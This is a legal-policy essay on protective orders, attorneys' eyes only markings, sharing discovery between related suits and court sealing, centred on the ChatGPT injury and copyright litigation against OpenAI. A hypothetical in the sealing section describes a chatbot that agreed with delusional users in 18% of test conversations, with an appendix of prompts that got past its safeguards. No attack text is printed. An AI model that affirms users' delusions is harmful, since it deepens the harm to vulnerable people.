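The attorneys' eyes only tier caused a dispute in the news organizations' cases. OpenAI had agreed to review up to 667,000 documents and had produced 26,971. The parties had told the court that OpenAI was marking about half of the documents it produced as attorneys' eyes only, so Wang (2025), in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, estimated that about 13,500 documents had this marking.

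The news organizations wanted to show some of these documents to a few of their executives. Documents in certain categories would stay off limits, and the news organizations asked OpenAI to list those documents, promising not to dispute which category a document belonged in. OpenAI wanted the news organizations' lawyers to go through all 13,500 documents again and choose at most 500 to show the executives. OpenAI could then object to any of the 500.

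Wang found it improbable that OpenAI had reviewed and marked so many documents without sorting them or building tools to do so. She saw no reason why the two sides couldn't identify the excluded documents together, and told them to keep negotiating. They also disagreed about the last of the seven categories, where she accepted OpenAI's proposal to exclude strategies to win customers and partners, relying on its assurance that this wouldn't cover documents about how people use ChatGPT. Safety claimants would want a similar assurance, because those are the documents they need most.

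It is hard to believe that half of what OpenAI produced needed the strictest restriction. Some of it surely did, since news organizations negotiate licensing deals with AI companies and could use OpenAI's business plans against it. But companies also have an incentive to overmark, because marking too little might expose a secret and the order sets no specific penalty for marking too much. The other side has to find and challenge bad markings, but its lawyers can already read the documents and have little reason to spend time on challenges for people who can't.

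### How closely judges look

Wang approved the authors' order in a day. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) examines how carefully judges usually review joint requests, using the dockets of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. A docket is the court's running list of what happens in a case. The researchers collected every entry that mentioned a protective order, classified 2,250 of them by hand, and trained software on these to classify the rest.

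About 45% of requests for protective orders were joint, compared with 17% to 26% in a study of three federal districts in the early 1990s. Judges granted about 96% of the joint requests. The true rate is probably a little higher, because the count of denials includes partial denials and requests dismissed as moot. In injury cases, where safety is most often at stake, judges denied only 3.6%.

Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 (54%) never denied one. Chance could explain part of this result, the study's most quoted. If every judge denied 4.1% of requests at random, about 35% of judges with exactly 25 requests would never deny one, and the share would be lower for judges with more requests. The 54% therefore still suggests that a minority of judges issue most of the denials. In a sample of 100 denials, three judges in Los Angeles's federal district issued 23.

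The researchers also read 300 of the orders that judges had granted:

- 32% mentioned good cause
- 17% gave reasons specific to the case
- at least 78% were exactly what the parties had proposed, apart from details such as the date and signature

Wang's order would be in the first group but probably not the second. It finds good cause "based on the representations of the Parties" that some documents will be confidential and that disclosing them would cause harm, but it doesn't describe any of the documents.

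High approval rates could have explanations other than careless judges. Lawyers may ask only for what they expect to get, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a judge or clerk might have discussed a bad proposal with the lawyers beforehand, leaving no trace on the docket. To test this, the researchers examined cases with two joint requests and one ruling, where the second request might be a corrected version of the first. If informal advice were common, judges should rarely have denied these requests, but they denied 7.7%, more than average. However, cases with two requests may be more contentious, so this test only partly answers the objection.

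The data are also old. A smaller study by the law professor Seth Endo suggests that little had changed by January 2018, when judges denied only five of 100 proposed orders. None of these studies covers state courts, where the coordinated ChatGPT injury cases are.

### What appeals courts require

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a judge has to examine a joint request for a protective order. The Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits require the judge to decide independently whether there is good cause. The Ninth and Eleventh let the judge rely on the parties' agreement at first. If someone later challenges the secrecy, the party that wants to keep it must show good cause. Most of the other circuits have no clear rule.

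The stricter view fits Rule 26(c) better. The rule has no exception for joint requests, and in 1995 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, rejected an amendment that would have added one. Its members worried that judges would start approving orders without good cause.

The stricter rule seems to make little difference in practice. In the three circuits that require an independent finding, only 24% of the 83 sampled orders mentioned good cause and 12% gave case-specific reasons, both lower than in the full sample. Standard forms may contribute to the problem. Engstrom and colleagues found model orders in 18 of the 94 federal districts, and only two called for the parties to explain why their case needed secrecy. In February 2026, Gjovik (2026) asked the committee that drafts the federal rules to study whether such templates bypass the good cause requirement.

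The Tumbler Ridge cases are in the Ninth Circuit, so the judge can approve a joint order without examining whether the documents need protection. The main safeguard is a later challenge to confidentiality, which seems to be rare. In Endo's sample, no docket showed anyone intervening to contest a confidentiality marking.

### Is easy secrecy worth it?

Claimants' lawyers have good reason to agree to these orders, because doing so gets them the documents sooner. A company that trusts its opponent to keep documents confidential will hand over borderline material instead of fighting about it. The lawyer's duty is to the client, and a family with a strong case may gain nothing from months of argument over which documents the public can read.

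Blanket orders, which let the company mark documents first and justify the markings only if someone objects, also save judges a lot of work. A judge who spent one minute on each of the 26,971 documents OpenAI had produced by July 2025 would need about 450 hours. Privacy and trade secrets are also legitimate grounds for secrecy, and even people who want to reform the rule accept them.

Opponents of reform, such as the law professor Arthur Miller, add that judges who can't easily keep documents confidential may refuse to order their production at all. Engstrom and colleagues doubt this, arguing that any harm from disclosure serious enough to justify refusing discovery would also be good cause for a protective order. Their argument seems right for a document that contains working attacks on a model. It is less convincing for a large, mixed set of files, where a busy judge might narrow the request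 rather than sort harmful documents from harmless ones.

The savings also look smaller once you count later cases. In the early tobacco suits, protective orders kept plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they found, so each had to start from scratch. The cigarette companies had to repeat the work too, but they could afford it much more easily than lawyers who mostly worked alone.

Chelsea Hanlock studied 595 suits against New York City police officers, 139 of which had joint protective orders. Most of those orders justified confidentiality partly on the ground that the city wouldn't produce the documents without it. By that reasoning, any company can create good cause for a protective order by refusing to produce documents without one.

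There is little direct evidence on whether discovery would slow down if judges denied protective orders more often. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge, told the Senate that tighter limits on these orders might speed cases up, because companies would settle early to avoid exposure. That would help some claimants, but nobody gets documents from a case that settles before discovery. In the sample of denials, 40% of the cases in which the judge completely rejected a joint request never got a protective order. Comparing how discovery went in those cases and in similar cases that had an order would be a good first way to study the question.

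A quick blanket order at the start of a case is probably reasonable, but nobody has to revisit it. Judges could reduce the harm with little effort by letting confidentiality markings expire when the case ends unless the company justifies them, at least for test results and incident records. Companies could still protect attack prompts and users' private conversations, but they would find it harder to keep an embarrassing email about a launch date secret indefinitely.

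### Laws against hiding hazards

Legislators have tried to stop protective orders from concealing dangers to the public since the late 1980s, when trial lawyers began to campaign against court secrecy. Congress held its first hearing in 1989. An early federal Sunshine in Litigation bill would have let parties give regulators evidence about public health and safety despite a protective order. Later bills would have required judges to consider public health and safety before approving secrecy. Legislators reintroduced versions of the bill every few years until the late 2010s, but none became law.

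Opponents repeatedly argued that judges already examined requests for protective orders carefully. In 2009 Judge Mark Kravitz, speaking for the Judicial Conference, asked Congress for evidence that federal courts were granting them without good cause. The docket study, which came fifteen years later, is the best evidence so far.

A few states did limit court secrecy. In 1990 Florida banned court orders that conceal a "public hazard", defined as something, such as a product, device or procedure, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The same year, Texas adopted Rule 76a, which allows secrecy for documents about public health and safety only if private interests outweigh the risk to the public and no less restrictive measure would work. Washington and Louisiana passed their own limits a few years later.

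Florida's law could soon matter for AI, because the state is suing OpenAI in state court. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service might not help it much, since the law's definition isn't limited to products. But the state would still have to show that ChatGPT has injured people and is likely to injure more, which is close to what the lawsuit itself is about. A judge asked to decide that question early in the case may well postpone it and keep the documents confidential in the meantime. Federal judges generally apply Rule 26(c) instead, so the law probably does little for people who sue in Florida's federal courts.

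There is little evidence about whether the state laws work. Roma Perez wrote in the title of a 2009 article that Florida's efforts "missed their mark", and Engstrom and colleagues warn that Louisiana's law is weaker than it looks. One opponent of the Texas rule predicted that it would drive legitimate businesses out of the state, but Texas still seems to have plenty of them. Better evidence would come from comparing how often judges refuse secrecy in these states and elsewhere, and what the public learns as a result.

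In 2022, a similar bill passed the state Senate but died in the Assembly in California, where most of the injury suits against OpenAI are. The Public Right to Know Act would have created a presumption against court orders that hide information about defective products or environmental hazards. A company could have overcome that presumption by showing a substantial need for secrecy that outweighed the public interest. Had the bill become law, OpenAI might now have to justify keeping its safety tests secret, if the court treated ChatGPT as a product.

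### Reading the documents with AI

A protective order may forbid people who are allowed to see the documents from using AI to read them. This matters because a large case can involve hundreds of thousands of files, and a language model can sort, summarize and compare them far faster than a small law firm could.

*Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Braswell, 2026) dealt with the problem in a Colorado employment discrimination case. Morgan, who had no lawyer, was using AI to help prepare his case. His former employer, V2X, wanted to know which tool he used and to restrict what he put into it. Morgan objected that this would put him at an unfair disadvantage, since the company's lawyers had their own AI systems.

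The judge made Morgan name any tool he had used with confidential information. She also added a clause to the protective order that bars both sides from entering such information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

- forbids it to store or use the information to train or improve its models
- forbids it to disclose the information to others, except where that is essential to running the service and they accept equally strict duties
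- lets the user have the information deleted on request

The user must keep written proof of these terms. The judge recognized that her clause would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools, and that this would hurt people without lawyers. Contracts that meet the conditions may be available only to organizations, or cost more than an individual can pay. She warned both sides not to mark too much as confidential, because every unnecessary marking now also bars the use of ordinary AI tools on a document.

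Orders that don't mention AI may have much the same effect. The original order in Morgan's case prohibited disclosure in general terms, and Braswell thought that uploading documents to a provider that stores them might already violate it. The authors' order in the OpenAI litigation allows disclosure to professional vendors that are reasonably necessary for the case and sign the undertaking. A lawyer who wanted to use a commercial AI service would probably need its provider to qualify as such a vendor.

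Lawsuits against AI developers add a complication because the defendant and its competitors make the best AI tools. If OpenAI is the defendant, a lawyer who uploads its test results to Claude or Gemini sends them to a rival. Using ChatGPT avoids that but puts the lawyer's questions and strategy on OpenAI's own servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would avoid both problems if the lawyer ran it on a computer that nobody else could access. The clause in *Morgan* is written for tools run by an outside provider, so it's unclear how it would apply here, but the risks it addresses would mostly be gone.

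The hardware and technical help would still cost money, which favors large firms over families' lawyers and university researchers. Even with a perfectly secure tool, an expert working on two cases would not be allowed to search both companies' safety tests together, because an order like the one in New York limits the use of documents to the case in which they were produced.

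## Sharing documents with claimants in other lawsuits

Suppose a family in San Francisco obtains OpenAI's pre-release tests of a model, and a teacher from Tumbler Ridge who is suing over the same model wants to see them. The teacher is a collateral litigant, a party to a related lawsuit who wants the documents produced in the family's case. If the family's protective order resembles the one in the authors' copyright case, the family's lawyer can't show the tests to the teacher's lawyer.

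The tests could still reach the teacher in four ways:

- The family's order could include a sharing clause that covers collateral litigants who agree to the same limits.
- The teacher could ask the family's judge to change an order that has no such clause.
- The teacher could request the tests from OpenAI again in the second lawsuit.
- A court system could put both lawsuits in front of one judge.

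The third way works because a protective order mainly restricts the people who receive documents. OpenAI can still give its own tests to someone else, and the judge in the teacher's case can order it to.

### Changing an existing order

The leading case on changing a protective order is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (Wisdom, 1980). Five chiropractors had accused the American Medical Association (AMA) and other medical groups of conspiring to destroy their profession. By the time New York State filed a nearly identical suit in 1979, the first case had produced more than 100,000 documents and over 100 depositions. A protective order covered 80 to 90% of this material. New York asked to see it on the same terms as the chiropractors, but the trial judge refused and offered only to consider requests for specific documents.

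The Seventh Circuit reversed the decision. Judge John Minor Wisdom pointed out that if New York's lawyers had known exactly which documents they needed, they could have requested them in their own case. He held that when changing an order would simply save a litigant from repeating someone else's discovery, a judge can refuse only if the change would "tangibly prejudice substantial rights" of the other side. The AMA and its allies would have to show which documents New York could never have obtained in its own suit.

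The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in *Foltz v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2003), which matters more for AI because that circuit includes California. Debbie Foltz and others had accused State Farm of working with a medical review company to cheat injured customers, and the case had ended in a confidential settlement. Customers with similar suits in state courts then asked for the documents. The Ninth Circuit divided the decision between two courts:

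1. The court that issued the protective order compares the two lawsuits and makes a rough estimate of whether sharing would avoid a lot of duplicate discovery. It also considers how much the company relied on the order.
2. If that court changes the order, the collateral litigant's court decides which documents the litigant actually gets, after hearing any objections about relevance or privilege.

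State Farm said it had relied on the order when it produced documents and settled. The Ninth Circuit gave that reliance little weight because State Farm had a blanket order and had never shown good cause for protecting any particular document. Most companies with blanket orders haven't shown it either.

The rule is stricter in the Second Circuit, which includes New York. In *Martindell v. International Telephone & Telegraph* (1979), that court refused to let the federal government see testimony that witnesses had given under a protective order. It generally allows changes to such an order only if the person asking shows that the judge shouldn't have granted it, or shows an extraordinary circumstance or compelling need. A family that wants documents from the New York copyright litigation would probably do better to request them directly from OpenAI.

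The Third Circuit uses a list of factors from *Pansy v. Borough of Stroudsburg* (1994), both when it grants an order and when someone later asks to change it. A judge considers:

- whether disclosure would violate any private interests
- whether it would embarrass a party
- whether the person asking has a legitimate purpose
- whether sharing the information among litigants would promote fairness and efficiency
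- whether the information is important to public health and safety
- whether the party that benefits from secrecy is a public body or official
- whether the case involves issues important to the public

The fourth factor seems to favor litigants in other lawsuits, but judges can also use it to support secrecy. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Case Management Order No. 11* (2026) applied the factors in multidistrict litigation over whether weight-loss and diabetes drugs damage eyesight.

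Judge Karen Marston weighed the factors for whole categories of documents that the parties expected to exchange. She found that producing them would promote fairness and efficiency within the MDL, which favored approving the order. Public health and safety weighed "only marginally" in favor of disclosure.

Changing an order can also take years. New York waited 16 months for the Seventh Circuit's ruling. The customers suing State Farm filed their request in September 1999, and the Ninth Circuit sent it back to the trial judge in June 2003.

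A litigant can ask for material even after the first case has ended. According to the *Cox Opinion*, a federal ruling in a suit over a Goodyear tire, claimants in other cases asked for an employee's deposition in June 2007, nearly four years after that suit closed. A late request may yield less, though, because an order like the authors' makes recipients return or destroy most documents when the case ends.

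### Agreeing to share in advance

A sharing clause avoids much of this delay. The best-known ruling in favor of sharing is the Texas Supreme Court's *Garcia v. Peeples* (Kilgarlin, 1987). Manuel Garcia was the only survivor of a crash in which his 1982 Buick caught fire after another car hit it from behind. He wanted to exchange General Motors' documents with people who had similar suits, but the trial judge had issued a blanket order against it. Garcia objected that the judge had relied on two sworn statements without inspecting the documents.

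The court told the judge to change the order. Justice William Kilgarlin reasoned that sharing saves claimants from repeating the same work, and that a company has to give consistent answers when its opponents can compare them. General Motors could protect its secrets by having recipients promise not to pass them to competitors. Chief Justice John Hill dissented, arguing that Texas's rules expressly let trial judges limit who receives discovery material.

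*Garcia* still matters to technology companies. In a sexual assault case, a Texas judge ordered Uber to produce five years of assault complaints about its drivers in the state and let the plaintiff share them with lawyers in similar cases. Uber asked the Texas Supreme Court to reconsider *Garcia*, according to TCJL, a Texas group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits.

Two more recent federal disputes show how much the result depends on who has to justify what. In *Sweet v. Polaris Industries, Inc* (Robertson, 2022), Kiley Sweet sued over a rollover in a Polaris off-road vehicle that she said had left her with catastrophic injuries. Polaris wanted a protective order for its engineering drawings and pre-production test records, which are fairly close to an AI developer's pre-release safety tests. Sweet would agree only if the order had a sharing clause. Under her version, lawyers in other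 rollover suits against Polaris could see the documents if they:

- signed a promise to obey the order
- accepted the Massachusetts court's authority to enforce it
- returned their copies when Sweet's case ended

Her lawyer would also give Polaris 30 days' notice before sharing anything, so that it could object.

Magistrate Judge Katherine Robertson refused to grant an order without the sharing clause. She thought sharing would help Sweet's own case, because Sweet's lawyer could compare what Polaris had produced in different suits and learn how other lawyers had used the same records in depositions. Polaris's lawyers could already confer with everyone who defended the company. Polaris warned that competitors might get its secrets, but it couldn't identify any harm from the sharing clauses that courts had included in five other suits against it, three times with its consent.

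The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California reached the opposite result in *Bueno et al v. Merck & Co., Inc. et al* (2023). The plaintiffs said that Singulair, an asthma and allergy drug, had caused psychiatric and neurological injuries. Thirteen judges were hearing 357 such cases, and the same lawyers led 356 of them. The lawyers asked only for permission to use the documents in their own similar cases against the same defendants.

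The judge refused because of *Foltz*, which requires a collateral litigant to show that the documents are relevant to the second case. A clause agreed in advance would let future litigants skip that step. She also reasoned that the clause wouldn't prevent duplicate disputes, since each judge would still have to decide what was discoverable. The lawyers could share the documents later by following the *Foltz* procedure.

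Robertson made the company show why sharing would be harmful, while the California judge made each future litigant justify it. Robertson's approach seems better in cases with this much overlap, because the Singulair lawyers had to seek permission to use documents they had already read.

A notice period like Sweet's could address much of the California judge's concern, because it gives the company time to object if a document is irrelevant to the second case. The clause in the Singulair dispute didn't include a notice period.

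### Asking the company again

The authors and news organizations suing OpenAI made new requests for evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. They first asked for two memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and for the depositions of every OpenAI witness who was testifying in both cases. At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the memos and Sutskever's deposition for attorneys' eyes only. But in her written order the next day, she called the production of "transcripts and memos" premature because the court in Musk's case had just released some material. The plaintiffs' lawyers then had to ask her which ruling applied (Brook and Nelson's letter in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

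A week later they tried again with a shorter list of depositions. Susman Godfrey's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a letter from the law firm that represents the Times, also asked for the notebook of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The plaintiffs had learned about it from newly unsealed filings in Musk's case. OpenAI had already produced at least part of the notebook in that case but had never searched it for the copyright litigation.

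Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the relevant parts of the notebook in March and the depositions on May 21. The witnesses were Brockman, Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and a representative who testified on OpenAI's behalf, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026). She found their testimony relevant to how OpenAI had commercialized its work, both as evidence in its own right and as "prior inconsistent statements" to compare with what the same people said later, as quoted in MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026). The second use is an example of Kilgarlin's argument about consistent answers.

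OpenAI then withheld the exhibits that lawyers had shown the witnesses, saying the order didn't cover them. Wang gave it until 5 p.m. the next day to hand them over or pay $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). The fine was tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. By then, the plaintiffs had spent more than four months trying to get material that already existed in one place.

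In February 2025, OpenAI itself sought evidence that authors had produced in their case against Meta, including written answers, expert materials and depositions, citing similarities between the two cases. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman refused because the "broad swath of information" wasn't proportional to OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). Two rulings are limited evidence, but they suggest that claimants should ask for a few named witnesses or documents and explain why each matters, which is hard to do if the first case is mostly secret.

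### One judge for many cases

Coordinating lawsuits makes it much easier for the claimants in them to share documents. In California's social media litigation, the *Stipulated Proposed Protective Order* covers every suit in the proceeding, any suit that joins later and any that the judge sends back to its original court. In the federal Uber litigation, the *Protective Order* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California likewise covers cases filed or transferred later. A new claimant can therefore use what earlier claimants obtained without asking anyone to change the order.

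Searches of public sources found no protective order for the ChatGPT cases in JCCP No. 5431. The judge may not have approved one yet, or it may be hard to find. It is therefore unclear whether lawyers in those 33 suits are allowed to share documents with the Tumbler Ridge families or the states.

California law would let the judge allow sharing. In *Raymond Handling Concepts v. Superior Court* (1995), a state appeals court upheld an order that let plaintiffs share a forklift company's documents with lawyers in similar cases. A federal judge in the same city would have to apply *Foltz*. In the two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's murder of his mother, her estate might therefore get a sharing clause in state court while a federal court refuses one to his estate, which is suing the same company over the same conversations.

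Coordination is also slow. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs petitioned for it on November 14, 2025, and the San Francisco Superior Court granted it in February 2026. Judge Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The delay most hurts people whose own cases were already moving. In *Wilk*, the panel that coordinates federal cases refused to combine the chiropractic suits because discovery in the first was nearly complete, and it expected that the others could use the results.

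The table compares the four routes.

| Route | Who decides | What someone must show | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing clause | Judge in the first case | Harm from sharing (*Sweet*) or relevance to each later case (*Bueno*) | 11 days from motion to ruling in *Bueno*, plus 30 days' notice before each disclosure in *Sweet* |
| Changing the order | Judge in the first case, then judge in the second | Overlap between the cases, weighed against the company's reliance on secrecy | 16 months in *Wilk*, nearly four years in *Foltz*, including appeals |
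| New request | Judge in the second case | Relevance and proportionality | Over four months for the Musk depositions |
| Coordination | A panel or judge chosen to consider it | Common questions, and gains in convenience and efficiency | Under three months for the ChatGPT cases, then six more to approve lead lawyers |

### Should sharing be the default?

Sharing documents reduces the work and expense of discovery. The lawyers who sought coordination of the ChatGPT cases expected discovery to involve terabytes of data, and few of their clients could pay for that on their own. Sharing also weakens one of the company's best objections, the cost of production, because a document it has already found, reviewed and produced costs very little to produce again.

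For safety claims, comparing productions may be even more valuable. If a company gives one claimant no test results for a model but gives another a full test report on it, the first can see that the company's search was incomplete.

Companies object that lawyers will use the documents to find new clients. The American Tort Reform Association (1992) warned in a letter opposing an Alaska bill that it would increase the number of lawsuits and reduce judges' discretion. The medical groups made a similar argument in *Wilk*, and Wisdom rejected it because the expense of litigation is no reason to put extra obstacles before someone with a genuine claim. He was right about genuine claims, but a damaging email can also help a lawyer recruit people with weak ones. Sweet's clause partly dealt with this by allowing disclosure only to lawyers with related suits, but it doesn't help an injured person who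 is still deciding whether to sue.

A second objection is that secrets are more likely to leak when more people have them, even if none of those people are competitors. Benham (2023) attributes this view to critics of sharing, who also argue that it lets collateral litigants avoid Texas's requirement to show that they need a trade secret for their own case. Polaris's failure to identify a leak is mildly reassuring, but it's one company, and leaks can be hard to trace. The risk is also much higher for a working attack on a chatbot than for a drawing of an off-road vehicle.

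Merck's third objection was that Singulair patients had different medical histories, reasons for taking the drug and injuries. Chatbot users differ at least as much, and they may have used different versions of the model. These differences are a good reason not to give one user's conversations to another user's lawyer, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of a pre-release test or an email about a launch date. Those documents are the same whoever is suing.

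A sensible default would therefore let claimants share test results, incident reviews and launch records after a notice period, but require special permission to share users' conversations and attack prompts. This would still leave a large gap, because Sweet's clause covered only suits against Polaris, and a similar clause for OpenAI would cover only suits against OpenAI. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which led the petition for coordination, have also represented families suing Character.AI, but clauses like these wouldn't let them compare the two companies' safety tests.

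### The states' suits

The states will have the hardest time arranging to share documents. The federal panel can combine only federal cases, and no court can combine cases from the courts of different states, so nine judges may issue separate protective orders, one for Florida's suit and one for each of the eight that followed it. If those orders limit documents to the case in which OpenAI produced them, a lawyer who works for both Idaho and Montana can't use documents from Idaho's case in Montana's.

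OpenAI could point to a 2007 ruling, *Massachusetts v. Mylan Laboratories*, which Polaris cited without success. Massachusetts wanted to share drug companies' pricing documents with the federal government and every other state. The judge refused, partly because Massachusetts admitted it didn't need to share them to win its own case, and partly because the other governments had their own investigative powers. The Justice Department faced similar resistance in May 2026 when it sought permission to use protected documents in other court proceedings and for law enforcement. NYP's *Defendants Response to Motion for Protective Order* (2026) replied that nearly every protective order limits the use of documents to the case at hand.

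The states suing OpenAI have a better argument than Massachusetts did. They have already filed suits with nearly identical claims, so comparing documents would help each of them directly. Their investigative powers may also be less useful than the judge in *Mylan* assumed. California, for example, says its subpoena to OpenAI produced little of use.

The simplest solution would be an agreement that lets each state use what OpenAI produces to any other state. The federal panel suggested this as one option for the chiropractic cases. OpenAI might accept it, since the same executives could otherwise face nine rounds of depositions.

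### The English rule

In England, the restriction applies automatically. Under rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that receives documents through disclosure, the English counterpart of discovery, may use them only for that case. There are three exceptions:

- someone has read the document to the court, or referred to it, at a public hearing
- the court gives permission
- the party that disclosed the document and its owner both agree

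Even after a public hearing, the court can restrict a document's further use. English judges have traditionally allowed a document to be used in another case only in special circumstances, and only if this wouldn't be unjust to the party that disclosed it. For especially sensitive material, the parties can limit access to named people through a confidentiality ring, which is much like the attorneys' eyes only tier.

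The English rule reverses the American default in principle, but claimants in both systems usually start under similar restrictions because American judges rarely turn down a joint request for a protective order. The main difference is that an American claimant can bargain for a sharing clause at the start, while an English claimant has to get permission or consent later.

Canada has a similar restriction, which the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Juman v. Doucette* (2008), a case from British Columbia. If OpenAI persuades the federal court that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in Canada, that restriction will apply to the families from the start, even without a protective order.

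## Sealing: when filed documents stay hidden

Someone who can't get a document from either side of a lawsuit can sometimes read it in the court's files, because the public has a presumptive right to see judicial records. Appeals courts tell trial judges to seal these records only for very good reasons, but according to the best available data, federal trial judges grant about nine in ten requests to seal.

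### What filing changes

Courts treat filed documents differently because much of the material produced in discovery has little to do with the dispute. A document a lawyer attaches to a motion is probably relevant, and the judge may rely on it. The public can't tell whether a ruling was sound without seeing the evidence behind it.

The federal appeals courts differ on some details, as Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) explain in *[Sealed Document]*, a study by most of the team that examined joint protective orders. But they generally require a judge who seals a document to:

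- find a compelling reason for secrecy that outweighs the public's interest, even if nobody opposes the request
- explain that reason on the record, with specific findings
- go through the material document by document, and redact passages instead of sealing a whole filing wherever that is enough

Trade secrets, medical records, children's privacy and active criminal investigations can all justify sealing. Damage to a company's reputation can't.

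The Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, is more lenient and accepts something close to good cause for at least some records. Several other circuits, including the Ninth, also accept good cause for documents attached to discovery motions that have little to do with the merits. California's state courts, which have most of the injury suits against OpenAI, also use a strict sealing test, but it doesn't cover discovery motions.

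Suppose a developer's testers pose as delusional users before a chatbot's release. Their report says that the chatbot agreed with the delusions in 18% of conversations, and an appendix lists the prompts that most reliably got past its safeguards. A family later sues in a California federal court and gets the report in discovery.

| What happens to the report | Who can see it | What the developer must show to keep it secret |
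| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer gives it to the family's lawyers | People the protective order allows | Good cause, often for a whole category of documents |
| The lawyers attach it to a motion asking for more test results | The public, unless the judge seals it | Good cause, if the motion has little to do with the merits |
| The lawyers attach it to their reply to a motion for summary judgment | The public, unless the judge seals it | Compelling reasons for each passage |
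| The lawyers show it to the jury at trial | Everyone in the courtroom | Reasons strong enough to close the courtroom, which judges very rarely find |

A motion for summary judgment is a request for the judge to decide the case without a trial because the important facts aren't really in dispute. At that stage, the developer could probably get the appendix redacted but not the 18% figure, which is central to whether the developer knew about the danger.

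Only 0.4% of the federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 reached trial, so summary judgment is usually the public's last realistic chance to see the report. If the family settles before then, the report may stay under the protective order permanently.

### How often judges agree

Engstrom and colleagues studied how judges handle sealing requests by analyzing the dockets of more than 2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011. They followed each case for three years, labeled 2,500 docket entries by hand, and trained software to classify the rest. By the software's count, judges granted about 89% of requests.

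The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers read more than 600 orders themselves, they found that judges had granted 96% of requests in full and another 1.6% in part. They suspect that the software misclassified some rulings on other kinds of motions as sealing orders, and that judges deny those motions more often.

Only about 3% of all the lawsuits had a sealed document, but the share rose to about 10% among those that reached summary judgment. A third of all sealing orders came at that stage, when the public has one of its strongest claims to see the evidence.

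Among judges with at least ten sealing orders, 12% or 15% never denied a request (the draft article gives both figures). Chance could explain some of these records, since a judge who denied 11% of requests at random would have about a 31% chance of granting ten in a row. But the researchers concluded from a simulation that chance couldn't explain all of them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are careless, because lawyers may ask only when they have a strong case. The orders themselves are more revealing:

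- just under half cited any legal standard
- about 40% were a party's own draft with little or no change
- about 10% tried to apply the law to the facts
- about 3% made a specific finding of fact
- more than half sealed entire filings

Judges who cited a standard most often cited good cause, which is usually the wrong one. Even at summary judgment, 32% of orders relied on good cause in circuits that clearly require a stricter standard.

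A judge can consider a sealing request carefully and still sign a one-line order. But a judge who examined a long filing passage by passage would often find something that didn't need to be secret, and would then grant only part of the request. Judges almost never granted requests in part, and they denied fewer than 1% on the ground that redaction or another narrower measure would be enough.

The dockets end in 2014 and don't include state courts, so the study is weaker evidence about the ChatGPT injury cases. A newer study by the law professor Elizabeth Rowe suggests that motions to seal in federal court still usually go unanswered. She found no response from the other side in about 90% of the 2023 cases with such a motion.

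### Why almost nobody objects

In the older data, the other side opposed only about 7% of sealing requests, expressly agreed to 18%, and neither opposed nor joined about three quarters. Engstrom and colleagues call this silence "shadow consent".

They trace it partly to protective orders. To oppose sealing, a claimant's lawyer who has treated a document as confidential for months would have to challenge an arrangement they accepted at the start. Lawyers who are paid only if they win also earn nothing extra by opposing a sealing request, and their clients may need money quickly.

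Judges have crowded dockets and are used to hearing from two opposing sides. If neither side objects to a request to seal, nobody points out its flaws and nobody appeals. Some local court rules make this worse. The Seventh Circuit requires a compelling interest, but the local rule for Chicago's federal court allows sealing for good cause. Nebraska's federal court doesn't require a motion to seal if a protective order already covers the document. A blanket order that a judge approved in a day could therefore keep a document out of the public record years later.

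Outsiders can object too, but Rowe found that they did so in fewer than 0.3% of the cases with a motion to seal. Their objections can still lead to disclosure. After two newspapers appealed over the secrecy in the national opioid litigation, the Sixth Circuit ordered Judge Dan Polster in June 2019 to justify it. He let much more information become public only after that order, according to *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019).

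Engstrom and colleagues propose a national rule on sealing, legal fees for outsiders who get documents unsealed, and better training and closer appellate supervision for judges. The fees seem the most promising. Rule 26(c) already requires good cause for a protective order, yet judges still approve joint requests without explaining what the good cause is, so they could disregard a clear rule on sealing too. Fees would give outsiders a reason to object. Courts already award them to people who improve a class action settlement by objecting to it, although some objectors mainly want the parties to pay them to withdraw.

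The federal rules committee has been considering a sealing rule since 2020, when the law professor Eugene Volokh and two advocacy groups proposed one. Their version would have unsealed documents automatically 60 days after a case ended, unless someone renewed the seal. The committee called inappropriate sealing "an important concern" but doubted that it was widespread enough to need a national rule.

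According to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a subcommittee then spent several years on narrower proposals, which would have stated that a protective order isn't in itself a ground for sealing. Some participants thought this unnecessary because judges already understood the difference, but the 32% figure suggests that many didn't.

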